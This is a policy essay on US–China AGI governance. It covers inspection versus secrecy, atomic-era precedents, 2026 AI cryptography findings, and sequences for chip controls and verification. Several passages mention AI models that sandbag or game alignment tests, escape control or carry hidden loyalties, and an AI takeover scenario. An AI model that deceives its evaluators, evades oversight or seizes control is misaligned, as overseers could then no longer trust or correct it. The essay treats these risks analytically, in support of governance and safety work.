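*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* treats the satellite organization as proof that a joint project in a strategic technology can work. The United States, which led in the technology, gave up control by accepting a smaller share under the permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 than the majority it held under the interim ones of 1964. But an international satellite call needs a ground station in another country, so the Americans couldn't run a worldwide system without partners, whereas a country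 with the best AI could use it at home without them.

It is probably easiest for a government to promise to open a national project to other countries before the project starts, when no one knows whether it will lead or whether its models will frighten the people who build them. A later president could still break the promise, and Congress could repeal the law behind it. The commitment would be harder to undo if foreign inspectors oversaw the chips and allies held part of the key to the weights.

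## Secret research or research open to inspection

Foreign inspectors could oversee a project's chips and still know very little about its research. Lead-first planners want to keep that research secret, because a rival that understands a new training method can start using it. Restraint-first planners worry that each government will assume the worst about whatever it can't see. The two positions are partly compatible, since revealing some of the secrets that developers value most would do little to reassure a rival.

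### What a rival would want to see

AI companies already treat most frontier research as trade secrets. Classification would go further, because the government would allow only people it had vetted to see the research and would prosecute anyone who leaked it.

A program that aims at a national lead would probably classify model weights first. Training methods, including algorithms, recipes for mixing data and lessons from failed experiments, help a developer build the next model. Evaluation results show what a model can do, for instance in cyberattacks or biology, and therefore how large the lead is. Compute totals show how quickly the program could grow, and a list of sites would help an enemy choose targets.

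A government that had agreed to limits would want to know how many chips its rival had, whether the rival was using any to train a prohibited model, how capable its best model was, and whether AI research was close to running without people. The government wouldn't need the weights for any of this, because it could learn nearly as much from supervised tests of the model.

| Item | Reassurance to a rival | Capability leaked |
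|---|---|---|
| Safety rules and risk thresholds | A little, since they are only promises | Almost none |
| Compute totals and data center locations | A lot about the size of a program, less about its purpose | Almost none, though they reveal targets |
| Size and length of each training run | A lot, if the agreement limits compute | Little |
| Evaluation scores | A lot, if the agreement limits capability and the tests are sound | Little about methods, but a lot about who is ahead |
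| The tests themselves | Some, since a rival needs them to judge the scores | Some, since a developer could train a model on them |
| Full training logs | A lot | A good deal |
| Training code and algorithms | A lot, if the agreement restricts research | Most of what a follower needs besides chips and data |
| Model weights | Little beyond what supervised tests show | The whole model |
| Security arrangements | Little | None directly, but they help a thief |

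Governments could exchange the first three items without giving up much, and could keep weights and security arrangements secret without alarming each other much. The serious conflict is over logs, code and algorithms, and it is worst under an agreement that bans certain kinds of research, as MIRI's draft does. Evaluation scores can be misleading, because a developer who wanted a model to look harmless could test it carelessly or train it to do badly on the tests.

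### When inspection reveals too much

The best-known account of this problem is *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, by the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019). Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, although rivals could often save money by agreeing to arm less. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a government can prove it isn't cheating by allowing inspections. But those inspections will also show its rival things that would help the rival in a war.

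In their model, one country can secretly try to arm and the other watches. Each attempt costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*, which is higher when inspectors are allowed in. The watcher rewards compliance, but can offer at most *S*, the amount the deal saves the two countries together. Let *G* be what the cheat gains from arming successfully rather than being punished. Leaving out the discounting of future payoffs, a deal can deter cheating if

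[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward the cheat expects to lose, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Suppose the deal saves 5 points, successful arming is worth 40 and each attempt subtracts half a point. The watcher must then detect at least 26 percent of failed attempts if each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, and at least 67 percent if the chance is 10 percent.

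Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. They also derive a maximum level of openness, the security requirement, beyond which the watcher learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the deal. If this maximum were 50 percent in the example, the two countries could control the slower technology but not the faster one. Faster AI research would raise the minimum in the same way.

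In the model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspections could be as thorough as necessary. This gives planners a reason to spend money on inspection methods that reveal less beyond compliance. But the model assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm, and AI inspectors could easily mistake permitted training for prohibited training. AI's civilian value adds to the difficulty, since governments want to limit military technology without giving up its civilian uses, as *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out.

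The starkest historical case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured Washington, and that failure contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did manage to limit large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

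Governments may also cite security as an excuse for refusing limits they dislike for other reasons, and the historical record doesn't always show whether the security concern was real. Iraq suffered so much for its secrecy, though, that security seems unlikely to have been just an excuse there. In an AI agreement, China's position might resemble Britain's, since inspectors would learn how well its chips work. The United States would worry more about revealing how its companies train their models.

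### Chips, training logs and algorithms

Coe and Vaynman argue that inspections are riskiest when the restricted item is small, quick to make and hard to tell from civilian goods, and when other secrets are kept in the same place. They contrast a ban on producing bomb material, which inspectors can check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning existing material into weapons, work that a government could do quickly at any of many military bases.

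Counting chips is more like checking the large plants. Most AI chips are in big buildings that use a lot of power, and in the United States private companies own most of them. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that inspectors could still learn about hardware vulnerabilities and a site's security systems. They cite a precedent in the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory using only certified sensors with a fixed resolution. Chip inspectors could likewise carry meters or cameras that both governments had tested and that recorded only what the count required.

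Training logs are harder to open to inspection. They record how a run went over time, including how many chips it used, when it crashed and how quickly the model improved. An inspector could use a log to confirm that a run stayed below a compute limit, but an engineer could also use it to work out which settings and data had helped. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest automated inspectors that report only whether a run complied. These would work for a numerical limit, since a program can add up chips and hours, but much less well for a rule against "dangerous" research, because somebody has to read the details to decide what is dangerous.

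Filtering what inspectors learn does little to protect an algorithm, because an inspector who understands it well enough to judge it can usually describe it to colleagues at home. The governments could restrict such inspections to a few people, but those people might also be the ones best able to use what they learned. The only other way to remove the conflict is for the governments to stop caring whether their rival has the algorithm, as Plan A proposes.

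### Atomic secrecy by law

The United States faced a similar choice about atomic research in 1945. On August 12, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official account of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth report explained the physics and the main ways of producing bomb material, but left out the design of the bombs and much of the chemistry and engineering. It also determined what the project's scientists could discuss, since they had to keep quiet about anything it left out.

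Soviet readers learned from the Smyth Report, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, which production methods had worked. A Russian translation appeared early in 1946. Readers could also learn from what was removed. The first printing mentioned a by-product that could stop a reactor's chain reaction, and a later American edition dropped the passage, but the Russian translation included it.

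Congress then made secrecy the rule with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The act defined "restricted data" as all information about making atomic weapons, producing their material or using that material for power. Such information was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even someone outside the government, until a new Atomic Energy Commission released it. The act also barred exchanges with other countries on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Countries never agreed on safeguards, so the exchanges did not take place.

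The law's most visible effect was to cut off Britain, an ally whose scientists had helped build the bomb. Britain tested its own in 1952. The Soviet Union had already received the design of the plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a spy in the British team at Los Alamos. Secrecy may still have slowed later Soviet work, but it hindered people who obeyed the law more than it hindered spies.

The United States partly opened its nuclear research after President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, four months after the first Soviet test of a thermonuclear device. A 1954 act let private companies see reactor information and let the government share it with countries that signed cooperation agreements. In 1955, scientists from both blocs compared reactor data in Geneva, but weapon designs stayed secret. The opening helped create the system of international inspection that began with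 the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, but it also spread skills useful for making weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water, and separated it with a method the United States had made public.

Officials could open part of atomic research because a power station differs from a bomb, even if India showed that the two overlap. AI has no such clear division, since a method for training a better programming assistant may also train a better cyberweapon. An AI law modeled on the act of 1946 would therefore either cover a large part of the software industry or leave out much of what a rival wanted.

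### The cryptography findings of December 2026

American secrecy about AI research is still improvised, as a recent case in code-breaking shows. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks that researchers had found with an AI model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use, so publication did little harm.

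VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that at least three companies privately told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could, given enough compute. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, was alarmed, partly because China might steal the work. The administration asked the companies to pause, but it is unclear whether all of them did.

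The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to halt this cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (summarized in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Exactly what the government asked for is therefore still uncertain.

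The two companies gave their own account in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on December 5. It doesn't mention a pause. The companies wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

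Like the Smyth report, this discloses that something can be done but not how. Even that helps a rival. The companies ruled out the new American standards for quantum-resistant encryption and said the weaknesses were mathematical, so a foreign laboratory now has a better idea of where to search. They still had a good reason to disclose it, because users need to know which systems to replace.

Withholding the exact dates makes it harder for outsiders to estimate how quickly unreleased models are improving. Such an estimate would help a competitor measure the American lead, but a treaty partner would want it to judge how close the United States was to an agreed limit.

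Secret restraint also can't reassure a rival. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. Beijing can't verify any of this, and it would not know if American companies stopped their code-breaking research. If they moved that research to a small team working with the NSA, Chinese officials might reasonably conclude that the United States was acquiring a weapon. Inspection would raise the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, in which two secrets are kept in one place. A Chinese inspector with access to the companies' tests in 2026 might have seen the weaknesses before American users had any warning.

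Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award, objected to slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026) argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that careful disclosure is essential but is different from slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it, and nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The companies cited this argument in their statement. Goldwasser and the companies all have a stake in the question, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products and they would rather not have the government halt their research.

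The argument for open research is strong in cryptography because defenders can replace a weak cipher once they know about it. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, plan to finish moving their own systems to quantum-resistant encryption in the first half of 2027. The argument applies only partly to AI research. Publishing a flaw in a safety method lets other developers fix it, but publishing a more efficient training method mainly lets them build stronger models sooner.

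### Open research under Plan A

*AI 2040* proposes making all AI research public rather than classifying it. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that research transparency is the plan's second principle, after buying time. Roughly, everyone could see anything that one AI researcher can see, such as training code or designs for new models, and anyone could run the same experiments. Model weights would stay locked away, even from the researchers, and customers' data would stay private.

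Governments would then not have to write every rule in advance. They would watch the research, object to whatever worried them and perhaps agree to ban it.

Ajeya Cotra supports this part of the plan because of her experience working at METR, an organization that assesses the risks of AI models. METR recently studied how likely AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are to escape control. It had to show that anything it wanted to publish was closely connected to that risk. It could ask about particular dangers, such as whether a model reasons in a form that people can't read, but it couldn't ask a company to describe its whole training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact them. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss everything it had learned. A friend of Cotra's compared the study to checking a building's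 security without blueprints, by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked.

If research were open, outsiders could notice dangers they hadn't known to ask about. Researchers at competing companies would have the expertise and the motive to report violations. It would also be much harder for a company to build secret loyalties into AI systems that governments and armies rely on.

Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against trusting auditors too much before the science is ready. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its safety policy without knowing whether the policy makes anyone safer. This is a serious problem for any agreement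 that limits research according to its risk, but less so for one that only requires counting chips.

Openness speeds up the follower. If copying already supplies most of China's progress, as Gan's estimates imply, publishing everything would remove much of the American lead in models. Cotra acknowledges this objection, as well as the loss of extremely valuable company secrets, and expects the world will have to settle for something more limited, based on outside audits.

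Plan A accepts the loss and relies on the shared ceiling to contain it. It also aims for most improvement to come from larger training runs, which inspectors can measure. A new model design fits in a short paper, but other knowledge is harder to copy, such as a huge library of practice tasks or software tuned to particular chips.

These answers are good while the agreement lasts. If it collapsed, each government could destroy the chips the other had added, but both would still know what they had learned from the open research. A hidden project could also take its methods from public research, so it would need only the chips. Total openness therefore makes an accurate count of chips more important, and would be reckless if a large share were missing from the count.

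### What rivals can safely share

Most proposals for sharing between the United States and China are far more modest. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) recommends starting with nontechnical subjects, such as risk management, incident reporting and the thresholds at which a model becomes worrying. The United States could learn from China about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

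RAND is warier of technical safety work because much of it also makes models more useful. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it follow American values or Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking ability can become training material for hackers. Research on how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which especially help Chinese developers who are short of chips. Safety technology can also encourage people to take more risks. American officials once withheld a safety technology for nuclear weapons from Pakistan, partly because they feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch. They had shared the same kind of technology with the Soviet Union, whose experts they already knew.

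Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers of cooperation: it could advance AI everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose other national secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm. They think rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and shared protocols than on shared infrastructure or model evaluation. A method for proving how much compute a training run used, for example, probably wouldn't make anyone's AI more capable. But a partner might hide a back door in the method and later use it to fake compliance. Developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk.

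American and Chinese researchers already routinely share some of their work. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would go further into technical matters. He wants the two governments to share ways of testing whether a model can design new pathogens or deliberately evade its operators. He would weigh the safety gained against the capability leaked, so a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. The rule is sensible, but nobody can yet measure either number that precisely, and a 2 percent gain on the wrong task could matter more than a large gain on another. If a discussion became too risky, Sheehan would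 move it to general approaches to testing.

The American plan to exchange testing methods with China, which Bessent described in November, is in the area that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder. It could still be worthwhile if negotiators share the purpose and design of tests but withhold the most dangerous questions. American officials would also learn whether their Chinese counterparts had thought seriously about a danger. Sheehan considers this useful evidence even when neither side trusts the other's promises.

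None of these three studies was meant to define what a verified slowdown would require. Sharing definitions and testing methods reveals little sensitive information, but a government could adopt all of them and still train a prohibited model in secret. Joint research on verification is the main form of cooperation that reveals little now and could later show whether a rival was complying. It commits neither government to opening its laboratories, so a planner who wants to protect an American lead can support it too.

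## Which orders of steps could serve both plans

Supporters of a national lead and supporters of international restraint can both back research on verification now. Most of their other early steps conflict if governments take them at the same time, but some might work in sequence. A sequence serves both plans if it can end in a verified agreement and still leaves the United States ahead if China refuses one.

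Five sequences cover most of what people have proposed:

- Build a long lead, then offer China a deal, as McGuire recommends.
- Offer a deal first, and announce which controls will follow if China refuses. Salib and Goldstein's proposal comes close to this.
- Tighten controls and hold talks at the same time without linking them, as the United States did in late 2026.
- Trade access to tracked chips for inspections, one stage at a time, while keeping controls on chipmaking equipment.
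- Have each country count the other's chips first, and negotiate limits later.

Four questions help compare the possible orders of steps. Does the first step leave the later ones possible? Will each government want to continue after it gets its first benefit? Can inspectors still find and count the chips? Is there enough time? The American and Soviet plans of 1946 both did badly on the second question, because each would have let one side get its main benefit and then abandon the plan.

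### Routes from today's race to an agreement

Marsh's Plans A and B assume that the US government takes very powerful AI seriously. In Plan C, companies race with little government involvement, but the leading ones worry about alignment and gather as much computing power as they can, hoping to use their lead to work on safety later. In Plan D, the leading company isn't worried, and only a handful of its employees work on the risks. Marsh thinks a takeover by AI or by a small group is at most about half as likely under Plan A as under Plan B, and considers C and D worse than either. But C and D are also the most likely, so an early step should be worth taking even if the government never adopts A or B.

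MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* describes four scenarios, rates the dangers of each, and considers how the world might move from one to another. The route it recommends begins with building an "off switch", the technology, laws and institutions that governments would need to stop dangerous AI development worldwide. Governments could build this before deciding whether to use it.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or bad values | Possible route to a halt |
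|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light government involvement, as today | High | High | Medium | Medium | Governments build the off switch directly |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High | The project's leaders decide it is too dangerous and persuade other countries to stop too |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium | Mutual monitoring grows into an agreement |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium | |

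The ratings come from people who already wanted a halt. The routes are more useful here, because they show that a national lead doesn't rule out an agreement. A national project might even make a halt easier by gathering AI development in a few places. But the people running it might have to give up their power, and they would have to recognize the danger while under pressure to win. An agreement could also turn into a sabotage standoff if one country caught the other cheating.

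The map leaves out the risk of catastrophe at each step, so a route through a national project is more dangerous than the map shows. A planner who chooses that route should have a good reason for not building the off switch directly.

### How the five sequences compare

| Sequence | Are later steps still possible? | Will both sides want to continue? | Can inspectors count the chips? | Is there time? |
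|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead first, deal later | Yes, if verification work starts early | China may; the United States may not | Less well each year | Probably not, unless verification work starts in 2027 |
| Offer first, controls as the penalty | Yes | Only if China believes both the threat and the promise | About as well as now, if the deadline is short | Yes |
| Controls and talks together | Yes | Yes, but neither has to go further | Less well each year | Only with a deadline |
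| Tracked chips for inspections | Yes | Yes, if each exchange is small and reversible | Better after each stage | Yes, if visits start before monitoring devices are ready |
| Counting first, limits later | Yes | Uncertain for China | Best of the five | Yes, if counting starts in 2027 |

These are judgments, and a few are close. The low marks for building a lead first depend partly on how quickly the lead could grow. The choice between the last two sequences depends on what China would want in return for being counted.

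### Building the lead first

The Institute for Progress (IFP) has published a detailed plan for lengthening the American lead that also includes verification work. IFP puts the current lead at about eight months and thinks it could exceed two years in the best case. Tighter controls on chips and equipment might raise the American advantage in computing power from about tenfold to well over a hundredfold, which IFP expects to add several months to the lead. It also cites an industry estimate that stopping distillation would add about seven months. Together with the current eight, that makes 15, so the "several" months from tighter controls would have to be more than nine for the lead to exceed two years. Much of the effect of equipment controls would also come after 2028.

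A long lead would not remove the need for a deal. Marsh sees three options for a leader in the middle of an intelligence explosion: keep racing and hand control to a superhuman AI, sabotage the followers, or make an agreement with them. Marsh considers the first two terrible, because handing over control probably leads to an AI takeover and sabotage could start a world war. But a deal made then would be harder to check than one made now, because both countries would have spent years building chips and hiding what they were doing. The American government might also want a deal less, since a safer lead makes racing more attractive.

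This sequence is easier to defend for existing controls than for new ones. China has resented the existing controls since 2022, and lifting them now would give up leverage without restoring all the lost trust. An American negotiator can reasonably keep them until China offers something in return. New controls would cause new resentment and may give Chinese companies more reason to hide their chips.

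### Making an offer before adding controls

Marsh is unsure whether export controls help or hurt, because pressure may move Beijing if it is stalling, but may make Washington lose interest in a deal if both governments had wanted one. The main advantage of making a sincere offer first is that it would give Washington some evidence about whether Beijing is stalling or wants a deal before Washington decides how hard to push.

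It would also give the controls a clear purpose, provided that Washington said which of them it would lift in return for a slowdown.

The penalty has to be something the United States hasn't already done. IFP lists four ways Chinese companies have kept getting advanced chips: licensed sales of the H200, smuggling, front companies' orders from foreign chip factories, and cloud services. The November rule covers much of the cloud access. China has ordered few H200s, so withdrawing the licenses to sell them would be a weak threat. Stopping smuggling and front companies would hurt China more, but Washington could hardly offer to tolerate either as part of a deal that depends on counting chips.

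Equipment controls would make a stronger penalty. Immersion lithography machines print fine circuit patterns with deep-ultraviolet light, and IFP calls them the most important bottleneck in making AI chips. American rules still block them from only part of China. But if Washington threatened to ban further sales in six months, Chinese chipmakers would spend that time buying the machines. The deadline would have to be very short, or the equipment ban would have to come first.

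If Washington imposes the equipment ban first, it can still offer China access to chips. This is very close to trading tracked chips for inspections, except that China faces a deadline. The deadline saves time but makes the offer look more like an ultimatum, especially to officials who already see safety talks as a form of containment.

Congress could unintentionally make this sequence impossible. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which IFP supports, would write restrictions on selling the best chips to China into law, and a president couldn't then offer to lift them without Congress. A waiver in the act for chips under agreed inspection would solve this. It might also reassure Beijing, because a law is harder to reverse than a president's promise.

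### Controls and talks without a link

IFP recommends a more ambitious version of what Washington did in late 2026. The US government would close the gaps in its chip controls and, at the same time, use its AI dialogue with China to draft guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. The two governments would also discuss which verification methods they might use and whether they or a third party would do the checking.

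Talks have survived new controls so far, so this sequence passes the first test. It does less well on the second because both governments can be content with what they have. China gets steadier relations with Washington, the United States keeps its controls, and neither has to open its data centers to inspection. Before the September summit, Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted that the May talks had produced no signed agreement and that the licensed chips still weren't shipping. After the Shenzhen meeting in November, Ng reported that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

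While the talks continue, Chinese factories make more chips, and the remote-access rule pushes Chinese labs away from foreign data centers whose records outsiders might see. The remedy is to give the talks a task and a deadline, such as exchanging lists of large data centers by the end of 2027. The sequence would then be much like the one that starts with counting.

Even so, this is the only one of the five sequences that a president who wants no deal today can follow. That makes it the most likely to be followed, which is a good reason to put verification work into it.

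### Chips for inspections

Marsh tentatively favors selling China chips with built-in verification while keeping equipment controls. However, those controls may also encourage China to develop its own machines, which in the long run might outweigh the delay they cause.

China could let inspectors visit one large data center, and in return the United States could let the owner rent a set amount of computing power abroad. If China then allowed meters on the center's power supply and network cables, the United States would raise that amount. Later stages could include sales of chips that report their location to both governments.

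At each stage, China will continue if the remaining stages are worth more to it than quitting with what it already has. A fixed series of chip sales would fail this test after the final delivery, when China would have nothing more to gain and could expel the inspectors. Washington would expect this and refuse to make the final delivery, which would give China a reason to quit one stage earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, so the series could fail before it starts. Renting access to chips avoids this problem because there is no final delivery, and access continues only as long as the inspections do.

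The United States would face the opposite temptation. It would learn more about Chinese chips from its first visits and could use that knowledge to design better controls. China would therefore want access to start when the first inspectors arrive, and would probably want to visit American sites too.

The trade would reduce the American lead, though perhaps only slightly at first. If well-enforced chip controls add about three months to the lead in 2027, and their effect is proportional to the computing power they deny China, then allowing China a quarter of that power would shorten the lead by less than a month. A planner who wants a lead might accept that loss in exchange for a reliable count of China's largest data centers. Allowing China all of it would be a much larger concession, and should wait until inspectors can tell what the chips are being used for.

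### Counting before limits

Scher and colleagues include a six-stage path to their treaty in which the limits come surprisingly late. They describe the path as one hypothetical route, not a recommendation.

| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets; track chips at home and declare some of the results; start verification research |
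| 2 | Set up secure lines between officials; report each year, in confidence, on their most consequential AI systems and the data centers that run them; give notice of very large training runs |
| 3 | Negotiate limits on training and research; test ways to check how chips are being used |
| 4 | Put the full treaty into effect |
| 5 | Work on alignment and the other problems that superintelligence would create |
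| 6 | Develop superintelligence safely |

Apart from the promise about cyberattacks, the first two stages mostly involve research and sharing information, and neither would force the United States to give up its lead in chips. They would also improve the later count, because sales records and power use can be compared with each country's declarations, and intelligence agencies can look for sites missing from those declarations before anything depends on the count. If the talks fail after the second stage, the United States will still know more about China's computing power than it does today.

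China's reasons for taking part are less obvious. American companies announce many of their large data centers and have to get permits for them, so Beijing would learn relatively little from an American list, while Washington would learn much more from a Chinese one. Beijing can't see how capable the unreleased American models are or whether an intelligence explosion has begun.

A fairer exchange would therefore trade different kinds of information. Marsh's suggested first deal does this by combining openness about AI progress with checks on large data centers. China would learn more from the openness, and the United States more from the checks. But rivals who find they are nearly level may speed up if they haven't yet agreed on limits. Reporting dangerous capabilities without ranking the two countries' models would reduce that risk.

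Counting first leaves a better record if talks fail, while trading chips for inspections gives China a better reason to agree. A sensible compromise is to propose mutual counting without offering chips, then offer revocable access to chips if Beijing refuses. A lead-first planner loses nothing by trying the offer without chips first. For a restraint-first planner, the main danger is that Beijing takes months to answer the first offer, so there should be a set date for making the second.

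### A calendar for 2027 to 2030

In Anthropic's favorable scenario, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028. Suppose the country reaches that lead in January 2028 and then slows down to work on safety. Suppose also that preparing verification takes one to two years, as in Astral Codex Ten's account of Plan A. How much of the lead would remain when a deal could be checked?

If American developers stop, the lead shrinks by one month each month. If they run at half speed, it shrinks by half a month.

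| Lead in January 2028 | Time to build verification | Work starts in January 2028; US stops | Work starts in January 2028; US at half speed | Work starts in January 2027; US stops in January 2028 | Work starts in January 2027; US at half speed from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 year | 0 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 12 months | 2 years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 24 months | 1 year | 12 | 18 | 24 | 24 |
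| 24 months | 2 years | 0 | 12 | 12 | 18 |

If verification work waits until the lead is in place and the United States then stops, some of the lead remains only if it was two years long and the verification system takes one year to build. In the second row, the lead runs out in January 2029, a year before anyone can check a deal. Starting the work in 2027 leaves some lead in every case except the one that combines a one-year lead, a two-year build and a complete stop.

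The rows for a 12-month lead are more realistic, since good enforcement of the chip controls and measures against distillation would probably produce a lead of 10 to 13 months. The table may understate how long a lead lasts, since Gan's estimates imply that a leader could stop for about twice as long as the simple arithmetic allows. But engineers could miss their deadlines, and Chinese officials would need time to examine American devices before trusting them.

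The United States could avoid using up its lead by developing AI at full speed until verification was ready. But it would then get no extra time for safety, and verification work that started in 2028 would finish between January 2029 and January 2030. That is after Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated AI research, which is the end of 2028. In *AI 2040*, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action.

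The other sequences fit this calendar more easily. If counting starts first, each government can begin a registry in January 2027, exchange lists of its largest data centers by summer, and allow a few visits before the end of the year. Monitoring devices would follow in 2028, or in 2029 if the work took two years, and limits on training could start as soon as the devices were ready. The United States would keep nearly all of its lead until the limits began. A staged trade, with rented computing power offered in exchange, could follow the same dates but would reduce that lead by perhaps a month.

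An offer in January 2027 with a deadline at the end of June would postpone any new chip controls by six months. Suppose those controls and the measures against distillation would together have added three to six months to the US lead over the year. If the gains build up evenly, waiting would reduce them by about one and a half to three months. Washington could reduce the loss by acting against distillation and smuggling immediately, since those measures don't need to be part of the offer.

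Running controls and talks together also fits if both countries start verification work in 2027. IFP's plan would cover the American half of that work, but it would not by itself get Chinese engineers to test the devices or Chinese officials to accept them, which may take longer. Building a lead first fits only if verification work starts equally early, which means giving up much of the lead-first order.

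### Steps that are useful to both plans

IFP's list has 23 recommendations in seven areas, from transparency about automated AI research to international cooperation. IFP looks for near-term policies that meet five criteria. They should target only serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be worth having even if automated research proves unlikely. They should also avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage or creating a regulator that is easy to misuse.

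None of the five criteria is about whether a step would make an agreement with China harder, so a list of low-regret measures can include both a much tougher chip embargo and preparations for joint verification. The criteria are sensible for domestic policy, but someone who wants to serve both roadmaps has to add a sixth, on hidden diplomatic harm.

| Step | How it helps a lead | How it helps restraint | Hidden cost |
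|---|---|---|---|
| A registry of AI chips and their owners | Finds smuggled chips | Provides a baseline for the count | A thief could use it as a list of targets; a low threshold would burden small owners |
| Verification research | Protects secrets during inspections; helps enforce controls | Makes limits possible to check | One country's tools may look like spying devices to the other |
| More government experts | Better enforcement and better estimates of the lead | Better negotiators and inspectors | Could help a president take control of the AI industry |
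| Intelligence on foreign data centers | Shows how far ahead the United States is | Helps detect hidden sites | The same maps could guide sabotage |
| Protection for model weights | Stops a thief from erasing the lead | Keeps third parties from racing ahead during a pause | Hides progress from rivals |
| Kits that stop a data center from training models | Let Washington hold its own labs to a slowdown | Let chips keep serving customers under a treaty | A flaw could let an attacker disable expensive hardware |

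The registry does well on this check. Marsh thinks the US government could start one without anyone's cooperation, by using its intelligence agencies abroad and its Defense Production Act powers to demand information at home. Some critics fear that counting chips would lead to surveillance of every computer. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an Astral Codex Ten post, replies that the largest successful training run on scattered hardware reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and that training one frontier model that way would take an estimated 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. A registry can therefore ignore home computers. The surveillance objection is stronger against MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s, which would cover many universities and small companies.

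Verification research seems most likely to help both plans. IFP estimates that barely 50 people work on it worldwide, even by optimistic measures. It proposes a consortium of companies and government agencies that would share test hardware, pay prizes and build a pilot data center. In one contest, teams would run real AI workloads under mock agreements and win prizes either for cheating without being caught or for proving that another team had cheated. This would test verification tools far better than a laboratory demonstration.

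IFP recommends having American intelligence agencies look for ways around the pilot's safeguards. They would probably find flaws that nobody else could, but Beijing would suspect them of keeping a few secret for later use. Inviting engineers from China and neutral countries to try to break the same designs would reduce that suspicion. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts that early research and policy will lower both the costs and the security concerns of a later agreement. The security concerns will fall only if the other side can examine the tools.

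Building government expertise could also serve both plans, although it needs more than money. IFP wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and a direct line to senior officials. Marsh would add a joint committee of Congress on AGI that could subpoena the heads of AI companies and would last perhaps two years. Marsh acknowledges that a more capable government might pass bad rules or concentrate power in the executive branch, but considers this a minor drawback. A committee drawn from both parties would partly address these risks by giving people outside the executive branch access to the same information.

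Protecting model weights is the most doubtful shared step, because it helps both plans only if the project also has a way to let inspectors in. IFP suggests starting with a secure government data center for running models, with a proof of concept costing $37 million to $50 million. A small site like that could be used to test security and inspection together before anyone rebuilt the large data centers.

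### Steps that help one plan

Building more power plants and data centers in the United States mainly serves the plan for a national lead. IFP supports the buildout partly because a stronger America would negotiate from a better position, but it also adds chips that inspectors would have to monitor and shortens the time a breakout would take. Preparing to sabotage Chinese data centers is riskier. Marsh warns that it could lead China to harden its sites or even attack first.

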